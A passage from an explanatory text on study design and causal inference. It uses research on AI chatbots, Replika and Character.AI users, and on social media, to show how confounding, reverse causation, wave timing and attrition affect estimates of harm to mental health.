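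Counting people who soon quit an AI companion as non-users would be a similar error. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the analysts deliberately made a comparable mistake. The event rate among treated patients was 0.56 times the rate among the others, apparently a large benefit. When the analysts emulated a trial properly, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with the result of the actual trial.

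*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three survey waves between 18 June 2024 and 8 January 2025. The middle column of the table describes one trial that would answer the question.

| Part of the protocol | A randomised trial | The emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who do not yet use AI often | Survey participants aged 18 or over |
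| Exposures compared | AI several times a week or more, or less often | The same, as participants reported it |
| Assignment | By lot | Participants' own choice, with weighting in the analysis |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Survey in which people reported their AI use |
| End of follow-up | A fixed date, perhaps a year later | A later survey, less than seven months on |
| Outcome | PHQ-9 score | PHQ-9 score |
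| Result to estimate | Difference in average change | Difference in average change |

Of 19,099 people at baseline, 15.0% used AI several times a week or more, and 16.3% returned for follow-up. The change in PHQ-9 score was 0.18 points lower for frequent users than for other people (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59), where a lower score means fewer symptoms. Other definitions of the outcome gave no significant effects either. The researchers also used causal forests, a machine-learning method, to test whether frequent use affected some kinds of people differently from others, and found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.81).

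HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the paper's suggestion that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding". That may well be right, but the emulation would probably have given a similar result even if the association in the survey had been causal.

One reason is the short follow-up. Daily users scored 1.08 points higher than non-users in 2025. If AI use caused that whole difference, and the harm built up steadily after ChatGPT's release about two and a half years earlier, the difference would have grown by less than a quarter of a point in six months. The confidence interval easily includes such a rise. Many of the frequent users had presumably been using AI for months before the first survey, so their first PHQ-9 scores would already have included any early harm.

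The exposure was also broader than in the survey, because "several times a week or more" groups people who use AI three days a week with those who use it all day. In the 2025 survey, 46% of the people in this broad category used AI less than daily. If they were no more depressed than the comparison group, the excess among daily users would average out to about 0.5 points across the whole category. That is also within the interval, so the two results do not contradict each other.

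Measures of how often people use AI also leave out what they use it for. Among the Chinese university students in *Beyond Frequency*, overall use of generative AI had no association with depressive symptoms (β = −0.016). But students who used it to search for information or to translate had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more.

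The loss of participants makes the result even harder to interpret. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them were in the analysis, too few for the causal forests to detect a vulnerable minority unless the effect on that minority was very large. If people who were becoming depressed were less likely to return, the estimated average effect could also be wrong.

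The emulation is evidence against a large harm that appears quickly. If the weighting dealt with both the confounding and the losses, frequent use raised average PHQ-9 scores by at most about 0.6 points, or 0.09 standard deviations, within seven months. Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI use is unlikely to cause increased depressive symptoms in most American adults. That is a reasonable reading for the average user over half a year, but the data provide little evidence about effects over several years or on people who rely on AI for company.

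### Replika users before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of Replika users, has nearly the opposite strengths. It examined a specific kind of AI use over a longer period and found signs of harm. The researchers searched the largest Replika forum on Reddit for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep". They then collected everything these people had posted on Reddit from a year before to a year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

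The comparison groups were people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. The last group had no starting date, so the researchers gave each member an artificial one.

To make the groups comparable, Yuan and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to use Replika from how often they posted, the words they used, and how much loneliness, grief or mental distress their earlier posts expressed. They grouped people with similar estimates and dropped any group with too few Replika users or too few comparison users. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The largest difference on any of these characteristics was 0.42 standard deviations before matching and 0.23 afterwards, just under the conventional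 limit of 0.25.

The researchers then calculated a *difference-in-differences*:

(Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

This subtraction removes any difference between the groups that stays constant, for example if Replika users have always written more sadly than other people.

The outcomes came from classifiers trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The share of Replika users' posts that expressed loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points relative to the three comparison groups. The relative rise was 1.3 to 1.8 points for depression and 0.6 to 1.4 points for suicidal thoughts. All nine comparisons were statistically significant.

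A difference-in-differences analysis cannot remove the effect of an event that happens to only one group at about the time it starts using the companion. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the 18 companion users interviewed often turned to AI during loneliness, grief or a breakup. If someone's partner leaves in May and they join a Replika forum in June, their posts over the next year may be sadder whether or not Replika has any effect. Matching people on the whole previous year would barely account for an event in its last month. This is the same problem as with Nora's flatmate, and a richer statistical model of old Reddit posts will not solve it.

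In the study's before-and-after figures, Replika users' expressions of loneliness barely changed, while those of all three comparison groups fell. Matching could produce this pattern. To find counterparts for lonely Replika users, the researchers had to pick people whose posts had been unusually lonely that year. Some of those people were probably just having a bad year, and their posts would become less lonely as their lives returned to normal. Replika may also have kept its users lonely when they would otherwise have recovered, but the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suicidal language is more worrying because it rose among Replika users while it fell in all three comparison groups.

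Yuan and her colleagues have shown that people's writing changes around the time they join a Replika forum, but whether Replika causes the change is still open. The date people joined doesn't establish when they began using Replika, and their Reddit posts can't establish a diagnosis. Joining may also change what people write, because those who explain why they wanted a companion often write about being lonely. Aalto University says the researchers do not consider the findings a definitive answer on benefit or harm.

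### Confounders that nobody measured

Researchers cannot adjust for a confounder they never recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. The *E-value* is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond everything already adjusted for, to explain away a result completely. A *risk ratio* is one group's risk divided by another's. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

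E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The American survey reported an odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio only when the outcome is rare. Here 26.5% of people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, so the outcome was common. The usual correction is to take the square root of the odds ratio first:

√1.29 ≈ 1.14

E = 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14) ≈ 1.53

Without the square-root correction, the E-value would be 1.90, which would overstate how robust the result is to confounding. The correction is only a rough approximation. Converting the odds ratio directly, using the 25.9% of less frequent users who scored 10 or more, gives a risk ratio of 1.20 and an E-value of 1.69.

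Researchers also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* does this for each association between one wave and the next. For the survey, that end of the interval is 1.15, which gives an E-value of 1.35. A confounder of that strength could make the association statistically insignificant.

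Such a confounder is easy to imagine. In the example with 1,000 people, loneliness was 1.9 times as common among users and tripled the risk of depression. The two associations need not be equal, so a factor only 1.3 times as common among daily AI users would be enough to explain the survey's result if it doubled the risk of depression. A history of depression could plausibly meet both conditions. For comparison, the sixteenfold excess of lung cancer among smokers in the British Doctors Study has an E-value of about 31, and nobody has identified a confounder that strongly associated with both smoking and lung cancer.

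A low E-value does not show that a confounder exists. It also does not account for other errors, such as depressed people overestimating how much they use AI.

*Negative controls* can provide some evidence of confounding. Researchers repeat the analysis with an outcome that the exposure cannot affect, or with an exposure that cannot affect the outcome. If an association still appears, something other than cause and effect must be producing it. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example from research on flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season. The association was virtually the same before the season, when there was little flu to prevent, evidently because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

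Depression before ChatGPT existed would be a good negative control outcome for studies of AI use. The American survey belongs to a long-running project that began as the COVID States Project, so some participants may have answered earlier waves. If people who use AI daily in 2025 already had higher PHQ-9 scores in 2021, AI cannot have caused that difference. The size of the 2021 difference would also suggest how much of the 2025 difference to discount.

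A negative control is useful only if it shares the confounder that researchers are worried about. The voice assistant users in the Replika study are a poor control for confounding by events such as breakups. Asking Alexa for the weather should not affect loneliness, but few people buy a smart speaker because of a breakup. So although these users' expressions of loneliness fell at least as much as those of people who did not post about AI, the comparison could not have revealed this kind of confounding.

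*Negative controls and how to use them* recommends that researchers decide in advance which bias they are looking for and its expected direction. Even so, *Negative controls* warns that an unexpected association may come from measurement error or missing data instead of confounding, and that two opposing biases can cancel out so that no association appears. In the 2021 comparison, for example, people who were depressed then and dropped out before 2025 would be missing, which might make the gap look smaller than it was.

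## Direction of effect: whether loneliness leads to AI use or AI use to loneliness

If lonely people turn to AI and it makes none of them lonelier, limiting their use would take away a comfort and prevent no harm. If AI use also makes people lonelier, the two could feed each other, and someone whose flatmate moves out could end up much lonelier than the move alone would have made them. A single survey can't distinguish these cases, because loneliness and AI use would be associated in both. Researchers who measure AI use and loneliness at every wave can compare people who were equally lonely in March but used AI to different degrees, and see who is lonelier in September. They can also compare people who used AI equally in March but differed in loneliness, and see who uses it more in September.

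### The cross-lagged panel model

The *cross-lagged panel model* makes both comparisons at once:

loneliness now = *a* × loneliness before + *b* × AI use before + error

AI use now = *c* × AI use before + *d* × loneliness before + error

"Before" means at the previous wave, and each variable is measured in standard deviations from the average. The coefficients *a* and *c* measure stability. If *a* is 0.7, someone one standard deviation lonelier than average in March will typically be 0.7 standard deviations lonelier than average in September, given average AI use. The cross-lagged coefficients are *b* and *d*. A positive *b* means that heavier users were later lonelier than people who had been equally lonely but used AI less. A positive *d* means that lonelier people later used AI more than less lonely people who had been using it equally.

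The model can find effects in both directions when neither exists, as Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed with algebra and simulations. Suppose that some people are always lonelier than others, that some always use AI more, and that these tend to be the same people. Nothing that happens at one wave affects the next. If stable differences make up 60% of the variation in each score, and people's usual loneliness and usual AI use correlate at 0.5, then two loneliness scores from the same person will correlate at 0.6, and any loneliness score will correlate with any AI use score at 0.3. The model will estimate

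*b* = (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.13

and the same value for *d*. AI use will seem to increase loneliness, and loneliness to increase AI use.

This happens because one questionnaire is an imperfect measure of how lonely someone usually is. A lonely man may fill in the first wave after an unusually good weekend and get an average score. His heavy AI use is then evidence that he is usually lonelier than his score indicates. By the next wave his usual loneliness has returned, and in the model the rise in his score looks like an effect of his AI use.

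### Separating stable differences from change

The *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model* splits each score into three parts:

loneliness = average at that wave + the person's usual difference from the average + temporary deviation

It does the same for AI use, then applies the two equations only to the temporary deviations. The "random intercepts" are the differences between people's usual levels. Nora's three loneliness scores of 38, 39 and 47 average about 41, so her deviations are roughly −3, −2 and +6. Her AI use averages 45 minutes a day, with deviations of −35, +15 and +20. The real model estimates usual levels more carefully and accounts for changes in the whole group. The coefficient *b* now measures whether people tend to be lonelier than usual after a wave at which they used AI more than usual.

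Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything about them that stays constant and has a constant effect. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* points out that this holds even for characteristics nobody measured. If Nora has always been shy, her shyness can't produce a false effect.

The model needs at least three waves, as *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* notes. With only Nora's scores of 39 and 47, nobody could tell whether the first was low for her or the second high. Two waves also provide too few numbers to solve the model. Two variables measured twice have four variances and six covariances, ten numbers in all, but the model has 13 unknowns. A third wave raises the totals to 21 numbers and 20 unknowns, which is just enough. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination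 over an academic year* cites warnings that estimates from small samples can be unstable with fewer than four waves.

Separating differences between people from changes within a person can change the conclusion. In *Beyond access*, a study of older adults in China, people who consistently used digital technology for fewer purposes also had consistently more depressive symptoms, with a correlation of 0.56 between the usual levels. But a change from a person's usual range of uses did not predict their later depressive symptoms (β = −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

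This separation can hide slow harms. A woman might have started using an AI companion three years before joining a cohort and become five points lonelier because of it. If her use and loneliness both stay high and steady during the year of the study, the random-intercept model treats them as her usual levels and leaves them out of its estimate of how one affects the other, so the estimate misses the harm.

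According to Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, defenders of the older model argue that many psychological theories are about lasting differences, not temporary ones. That is a fair objection to relying on the random-intercept model alone, but the older model would keep the woman's association between use and loneliness without showing whether she had been just as lonely before she found the companion. Only a measurement from before she started using it could show that. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects the case for going back to the older model.

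### Four waves in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults every four months for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey, including 979 who completed all four and another 466 who completed three. Of the 2,149, half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Their average age was 40.

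At each wave, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions, regular conversation and companionship. Between 26% and 30% had done so at each wave, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt during those four months and with a broader measure of their sense of social connection.

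| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling lonelier predict more social chatbot use four months later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more social chatbot use predict feeling lonelier four months later? | Yes | No significant effect |

The path from loneliness to chatbot use appears with both measures, so it is better supported than the reverse path, for which the evidence depends on the measure used.

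Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, while social connection is closer to a stable part of how people see themselves, so she would expect chatbots to affect feelings of isolation first. This is plausible, and it fits the idea of a slow harm that begins with a change in mood. If it is right, a longer study should find a decline in connection too, but nobody has followed these people long enough to check.

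The disagreement could also come from how well the studies measured isolation. A careless answer or an unusual week can easily distort a score based on a single question. When the earlier score misses part of how isolated someone felt, their chatbot use can reflect the part it missed. It would then predict later isolation without causing it. A broader measure would reduce this error and so show a weaker effect, or none.

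The two results may also be compatible. As with subgroups, only a test of the difference between the two effects could show that chatbots affect isolation but not connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Their results justify taking seriously the possibility that chatbot use leads to loneliness, but they don't show that chatbots cause people to lose friends.

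Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as moving home, breaking up or becoming a parent, which are the kind of confounder that could explain Nora's case. Breakups tended to precede a fall in social connection, but no life event predicted more chatbot use four months later. This is some evidence against such events causing both lower social connection and more chatbot use. But people who turn to a chatbot after a breakup may do so the same night and stop within weeks, and a comparison across four months could easily miss this use.

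The withdrawal trial by Zhao and colleagues independently supports an effect of AI use on loneliness, because the researchers chose at random who stopped using AI. But the participants mostly used ChatGPT for work, so the trial tested a different kind of use.

### Adolescents and students in China

An earlier study, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), found an effect in only one direction. It surveyed Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. This is the cohort from Vasiliu's review in which measured AI dependence rose within a semester. The analysis covered the 3,843 who took part in the second wave.

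Adolescents with more depressive symptoms in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn than expected from their earlier dependence (β = 0.104). The same was true of anxiety (β = 0.078). AI dependence did not significantly predict later depression or anxiety (β = 0.018 for both). By the benchmarks Huang and colleagues use, the first two effects are medium and the other two are too low to count as small. They conclude that panic about AI dependence is currently unnecessary.

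That conclusion is too strong. With only two waves, Huang and colleagues had to use the ordinary cross-lagged model, in which stable differences between people can by themselves create the appearance of a one-way effect. The false coefficient is larger when the outcome is less stable. Suppose depression scores correlated at 0.8 between the waves, dependence scores at only 0.3, and depression with dependence at 0.15, all because of stable differences. The model would produce a coefficient of about 0.11 from depression to dependence and 0.03 in the other direction, although neither affected the other. Both figures are compatible with what Huang and colleagues found, since the p-value for dependence predicting depression implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.009 to 0.045.

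The exposure was also very different from use of a current AI companion, because the questionnaire defined AI to include voice assistants such as Siri and social robots as well as chatbots. The published definition also lists ChatGPT, which came out at the end of 2022, months after the first wave. The result is best read as early evidence that distressed adolescents may become more attached to whatever AI they have. Adolescents who used AI to escape from problems or avoid being alone were later more dependent on it, while those who used it for information or entertainment were not.

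*Living with AI Companions* studied a more relevant kind of use, on Character.AI, but it also has only two waves, so it can't separate stable differences between people from change within them. Of the 439 people who returned after about a year, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted their use at the second wave as zero, and the results were similar when they excluded them.

Three waves are not enough to establish the direction of effect if researchers measure each variable only once. In *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, Liu, Gu and Shi (2026) asked 1,451 Chinese students about AI dependence in January, avoidance of unpleasant thoughts and feelings in March, and anxiety in June. Dependence had no significant direct association with anxiety (β = −0.030). More dependent students reported slightly less avoidance and,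 through it, slightly less anxiety (β = −0.077).

The same researchers found nearly the opposite in another sample of 865 students. In Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, students who were more dependent on AI in November were more distressed the following May (β = 0.284). But nobody had measured their distress in November. If dependence and distress already correlated at 0.45 then, and distress in November correlated at 0.7 with distress in May, the correlation between November dependence and May distress would be

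0.45 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31

without any effect of AI. The observed correlation was 0.312. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that measuring each variable once cannot show change within a person. For the question of direction, these studies add little to a single survey.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* measured its main variables in 1,200 students at all three waves, about eight weeks apart. Perceived support from chatbots did not significantly predict loneliness at the second wave (β = −0.043), but it predicted less loneliness at the third (β = −0.166). It also predicted more social anxiety at both later waves (β = 0.161 and 0.158), and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. So chatbots might comfort students but also make them more anxious around other people.

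The random-intercept model did not reach a stable solution, so these results come from the ordinary model. Students who are always socially anxious may also always find chatbots supportive, and that alone could produce the positive coefficients. The link with lower loneliness at the third wave depended on which other variables were in the model, with β ranging from −0.089 to −0.166. The share of students scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9 rose from 55.0% to 72.9% between the second and third waves, which is hard to explain because the average score (12.39 and 12.45) and the spread hardly changed. These results therefore do not establish either the benefit or the harm.

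### What a cohort of nearly 12,000 children can estimate

Social media studies have followed much larger cohorts than any study of AI users. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study recruited American children aged 9 to 10 between 2016 and 2018. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) analysed four annual waves of data on 11,876 of them. The children reported their time on social media, and their caregivers reported the depressive symptoms. Using separate reporters avoids a problem with many AI surveys, in which the same person reports both and low mood can colour both answers.

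The ordinary cross-lagged model fitted the data poorly, while the random-intercept model fitted well. It gave these within-person coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals for the first direction:

| Interval | Social media use to later symptoms | Symptoms to later social media use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline to year 1 | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.00 |
| Year 1 to year 2 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.00 |
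| Year 2 to year 3 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) | 0.00 |

Children tended to have more depressive symptoms than they usually did after years in which they used social media more than they usually did. Children who were consistently heavy users were not consistently more depressed than others. A survey comparing heavy with light users would therefore have found almost no difference, as the raw correlations between use and symptoms at each wave were between 0.02 and 0.06.

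The effects are small. Depression scores in the third year had a standard deviation of 2.52 points, so a coefficient of 0.09 corresponds to less than a quarter of a point. Even with almost 12,000 children, the confidence intervals extend about 0.05 on either side of the estimate. In a cohort the size of Folk and Dunn's, the intervals would be more than twice as wide, and an effect of 0.09 would often go undetected.

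UCSF's *Yes Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) presented the finding more strikingly, reporting that average use rose from seven to 73 minutes a day over three years while depressive symptoms rose by 35%. These figures are poor evidence of an effect, because social media use and depressive symptoms could both rise as children enter adolescence even if neither affected the other. The relevant evidence is the within-person coefficients, which are far less striking.

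In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on social media use in adolescence*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson went to the other extreme and called the effects so small that they were likely to be "statistical noise". If he meant chance, that is a poor explanation for the last coefficient, whose interval is well clear of zero. But a small bias could easily produce an effect of this size. The measure of social media use also changed from broad categories in the first two waves to hours in the last two, although the researchers transformed the data to allow for this.

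The most likely source of bias is something that changed during the study. The random-intercept model accounts for a child's permanent circumstances, but not for a new school or a parent's illness in year 2, which might lead to more time online that year and more depression the next. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* warns that such time-varying confounders can produce false effects in the random-intercept model, as in the ordinary one. Nora's flatmate is one such confounder. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These Are Not the Effects You Are Looking for*, argue more generally that separating differences among people from changes within them is informative but does not establish whether an effect is causal.

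Studies of other cohorts have found different results. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents over five waves and found that depressive symptoms predicted slightly more active social media use, with no evidence of the reverse. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study that found no effect in either direction, and a Dutch one in which problematic use predicted worse mental health but the amount of use did not. These cohorts differed in age, period and measure of use, so the results can all be true. A single large cohort may not settle the direction for AI, because AI products change faster than social media and people use them for more purposes.

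### When loneliness is both a cause and a result

If loneliness and AI use affect each other, the same loneliness can both confound the effect of later use and mediate the effect of earlier use. Researchers then need to adjust for it, but doing so removes part of the harm of earlier use from their estimate.

Suppose 2,000 people join a cohort and none is lonely. Half start using an AI companion, for reasons unrelated to their mental health. By the second wave, 40% of the users and 20% of the others are lonely. Loneliness then affects who uses the companion, so that 75% of lonely people and 25% of the rest use it at the second wave, regardless of whether they had used it before. By the third wave, 30% of the people who were lonely at the second wave are depressed, compared with 10% of the others.

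What would happen if everyone used the companion at both waves, or if nobody ever did? With constant use, 40% would become lonely and 18% would end up depressed. With no use, 20% would become lonely and 14% depressed. The companion therefore raises the risk by four percentage points. Here is what three analyses would find:

| Analysis | Used at both waves | Used at neither wave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
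| No adjustment | 23.3% | 11.5% | 11.8 points |
| Compare people equally lonely at the second wave | 30% or 10% | 30% or 10% | 0 |
| Marginal structural model | 18% | 14% | 4 points |

The unadjusted estimate of harm is almost three times too large, because lonely people were more likely to continue and were already likely to become depressed. After ordinary adjustment, the estimate shows no harm, even though some exists.

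A *marginal structural model* gets the right answer by weighting people instead of comparing them within levels of loneliness. Researchers calculate new weights at each wave, based on each person's history up to then. Among those who used the companion at both waves, 300 were lonely at the second and 150 were not. The lonely users had a 75% chance of continuing, so each counts as 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 people. The others had a 25% chance, so each counts as four. The weighted group contains 400 lonely people and 600 others, the same mix that the companion had produced among the original 1,000 users. The weighting removes the effect of loneliness on who continues but keeps the loneliness that the companion caused.

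The researchers then fit a simple model that relates depression to the history of use, such as the number of waves at which someone used the companion. They can then ask whether two years of use do more harm than one, the most important question for a harm that develops slowly.

Repeated waves make the usual problems of weighting worse. Researchers have to record the confounders at every wave, and extreme weights become more likely because each person's weights multiply across waves. Someone who had a 25% probability of doing what they did at each of four waves would count as 4⁴ = 256 people.

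Marginal structural models adjust for recorded confounders that change over time and are affected by past use, while random-intercept models adjust for unrecorded confounders that stay constant. Usami (2023), in *Within-Person Variability Score-Based Causal Inference*, proposes a two-step method meant to do both, by estimating the joint effects of an exposure that varies over time while controlling for people's stable traits. The method still couldn't adjust for unrecorded confounders that change over time, such as a breakup.

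### The interval between waves

Even a correct model can miss an effect if the waves are too far apart. Suppose that when people use AI more than usual, 60% of the excess remains a month later, and likewise for loneliness. Each extra standard deviation of use also raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations the following month. With *k* months between waves, the effect of use on later loneliness is

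*k* × 0.1 × 0.6^(*k* − 1)

| Months between waves | Effect at the next wave |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.004 |

The effect peaks at around two months and has almost disappeared after a year. A cohort with annual waves would miss it, while one with four-month waves, like Folk and Dunn's, might detect it. The null results from the ABCD Study have the same limitation. Children may well go online more on days when they feel low without this affecting their use a year later. Nagata and colleagues suggest following up with daily diaries and phone sensors for this reason. *Beyond access* also found that range of digital use and depressive symptoms changed together within the same wave, but neither change carried over to the next.

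Short intervals can hide an effect as well. Suppose heavy AI use one month leads someone to see less of her friends the next, and she becomes lonelier only in the month after that. A study that compared each monthly wave with the next would find no effect of AI use on loneliness, but a study with two months between waves would find one. If her friends took two years to drift away, both studies would miss most of the harm, and researchers would have to relate loneliness to the whole history of use.

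A study can find a false effect when its questions about AI use and mental health cover different periods. Researchers might ask about AI use over the past six months but measure depression with the PHQ-9, which covers only the past two weeks. A man who becomes depressed in February, talks to a chatbot every night, and feels better by the survey in June will report heavy use and little depression. If his depression returns in the autumn, his AI use will seem to have come first, when in fact it reflected the earlier episode. Folk and Dunn avoided this mismatch by asking about isolation and chatbot use over the same four months, but this means they can't tell which came first within those months.

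A cohort study of slow harms could combine the two timescales, for example by sending three monthly questionnaires at the start of each year for five years. The monthly questionnaires would show whether AI use or loneliness tends to change first, and comparisons between years would show whether the changes last. Each participant would receive 15 questionnaires and could stop replying at any of them.

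## Attrition: who leaves and how that distorts the result

When a participant misses a questionnaire, researchers can't tell at first whether she has left the study or will answer the next one. Nora did not reply in September of the second year. If she answers the following March, she has only skipped a wave, and the researchers know how lonely she was before and after the gap. They may still have missed her worst period, because someone who was in hospital in September and recovered by March can have ordinary scores on both sides of the gap. If Nora never answers again, she has left the study, and her last recorded loneliness score is 47.

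In the year-long study by Folk and Dunn, some people missed one of the four surveys, and Hedrih's figures imply that another 704 answered only one or two. Data from people who answered only once can't help estimate how a person changes.

A participant who gives up her AI companion but keeps answering the study's questions is still in the study. Her exposure has changed, and her later scores show what happens after someone stops. Researchers lose this information if they collect data through the chatbot itself, because anyone who stops using it also drops out of the study.

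### What leaving depends on

Statisticians classify missing data by what the absence depends on. Data are *missing completely at random* if the absence has nothing to do with the participants. For example, a faulty mailing program might fail to send one in ten invitations in a study of ChatGPT users. The study becomes smaller and less precise, but the people who remain still resemble the people who enrolled.

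Data are *missing at random* if, among people with the same recorded data, those who left do not differ systematically from those who stayed. The name is confusing because some groups can still be much more likely to leave than others. Suppose people who reported three hours a day on Character.AI at the first wave are half as likely to return as light users, but among people who reported the same hours, those who have since become lonelier return as often as the rest. The second wave will contain too few heavy users, but the researchers can still compare heavy with light users correctly. To estimate the average for the whole cohort, they can count each remaining heavy user twice.

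Data are *missing not at random* if dropping out depends on something the study didn't record, such as the harm itself. A man feels well when he answers a survey in June. In October he starts talking to an AI companion through the night, in November he loses his job, and in December he ignores the next survey. His record looks the same as that of a man who felt equally well in June and ignored the December survey because he was on holiday.

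Researchers can't test whether their data are missing at random or not at random, because the test would require the missing answers. But they can bring the data closer to missing at random by recording more. If they had surveyed the man in November, they could have predicted his silence from his answers. Nora's loneliness score had already risen by eight points when she stopped replying. Her data are missing at random if that rise explains her silence, but not if she stopped replying because she became much worse over the summer.

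### How similar losses can hide, exaggerate or preserve a harm

Suppose a cohort has 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users of an AI assistant. Over a year, 200 of the heavy users (20%) and 100 of the light users (10%) come to harm. Then 70% of the harmed heavy users leave the study, along with 40% of everyone else. The researchers will find

heavy users: 60 harmed out of 540, or 11.1%

light users: 60 harmed out of 600, or 10.0%

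The true harm is ten percentage points, but the estimate is about one, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 4.7 points. The study would therefore find no significant effect, and its interval would exclude the true value.

The researchers would see little sign of bias in their data. The return rate was 54% among heavy users and 60% among light users, which is not an alarming gap. Researchers usually check for bias by comparing the first-wave answers of those who left and those who stayed. That comparison could look reassuring here, because nobody had yet been harmed at the first wave.

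The table shows what happens when a different group has the 70% loss and everyone else still has a 40% loss.

| Who leaves at the higher rate | Harmed heavy users | Harmed light users | Difference | Odds ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves at all | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points | 2.25 | 100% |
| Heavy users who were harmed | 11.1% | 10.0% | 1.1 points | 1.13 | 57% |
| Heavy users who were not harmed | 33.3% | 10.0% | 23.3 points | 4.50 | 48% |
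| Everyone who was harmed | 11.1% | 5.3% | 5.8 points | 2.25 | 56% |
| All heavy users | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points | 2.25 | 45% |

Attrition exaggerates the harm when unharmed heavy users are the most likely to leave, perhaps because they have lost interest in both chatbots and the surveys. It can even make heavy use look harmful when it isn't. If the true rate of harm were 10% in both groups, the same pattern of leaving would produce observed rates of 18.2% among heavy users and 10.0% among light users.

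When leaving depends only on the outcome, the odds ratio survives. The general rule is

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (*h* / *l*)

where *h* is the retention of harmed heavy users divided by the retention of unharmed heavy users, and *l* is the same ratio for light users. If only harmed heavy users leave at the higher rate, *h* is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and *l* is 1, so the odds ratio is halved. If harm makes everyone equally likely to leave, *h* and *l* are both 0.5 and cancel out. Case-control studies depend on the same cancellation. Researchers who study lung cancer that way include a large share of the people who have it and a tiny share of the people who don't, and the odds ratio for smoking is still right provided that smoking did not affect who got in.

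This protection is limited. The rates of harm are still too low, and the difference between them has nearly halved. Average loneliness scores have no general protection of this kind. The protection also relies on the strong assumption that harm has the same effect on everyone's willingness to reply. Someone who is ashamed of depending on an AI companion may avoid a survey about AI companions, while a light user who has become depressed for other reasons may not mind answering it.

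The last row of the table has the lowest retention and no bias, because heavy users left at the same rate whether or not they had been harmed. A low retention rate leaves more room for bias, but it doesn't show the size or direction of the bias.

### A year with Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions* is the most detailed year-long study of companion users so far, but it lost most of its participants. The researchers recruited 1,182 American adults through Prolific between September 2024 and September 2025. All had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year. About twelve months after the first survey, 439 of them (37.1%) answered a second one.

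At both waves, people rated six statements about their satisfaction with life, mood, loneliness, sense of belonging and support from others. The researchers averaged the ratings into a well-being score from 1 to 7. They also measured the intensity of people's chatbot use (including daily time and how far chatting had become part of their routine), their use of chatbots for companionship, and their willingness to tell chatbots personal things.

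People who used chatbots more intensively at the first wave tended to do so a year later as well (β = 0.43). They also tended to use them more for companionship (β = 0.32) and to be more willing to disclose personal things (β = 0.28) by then.

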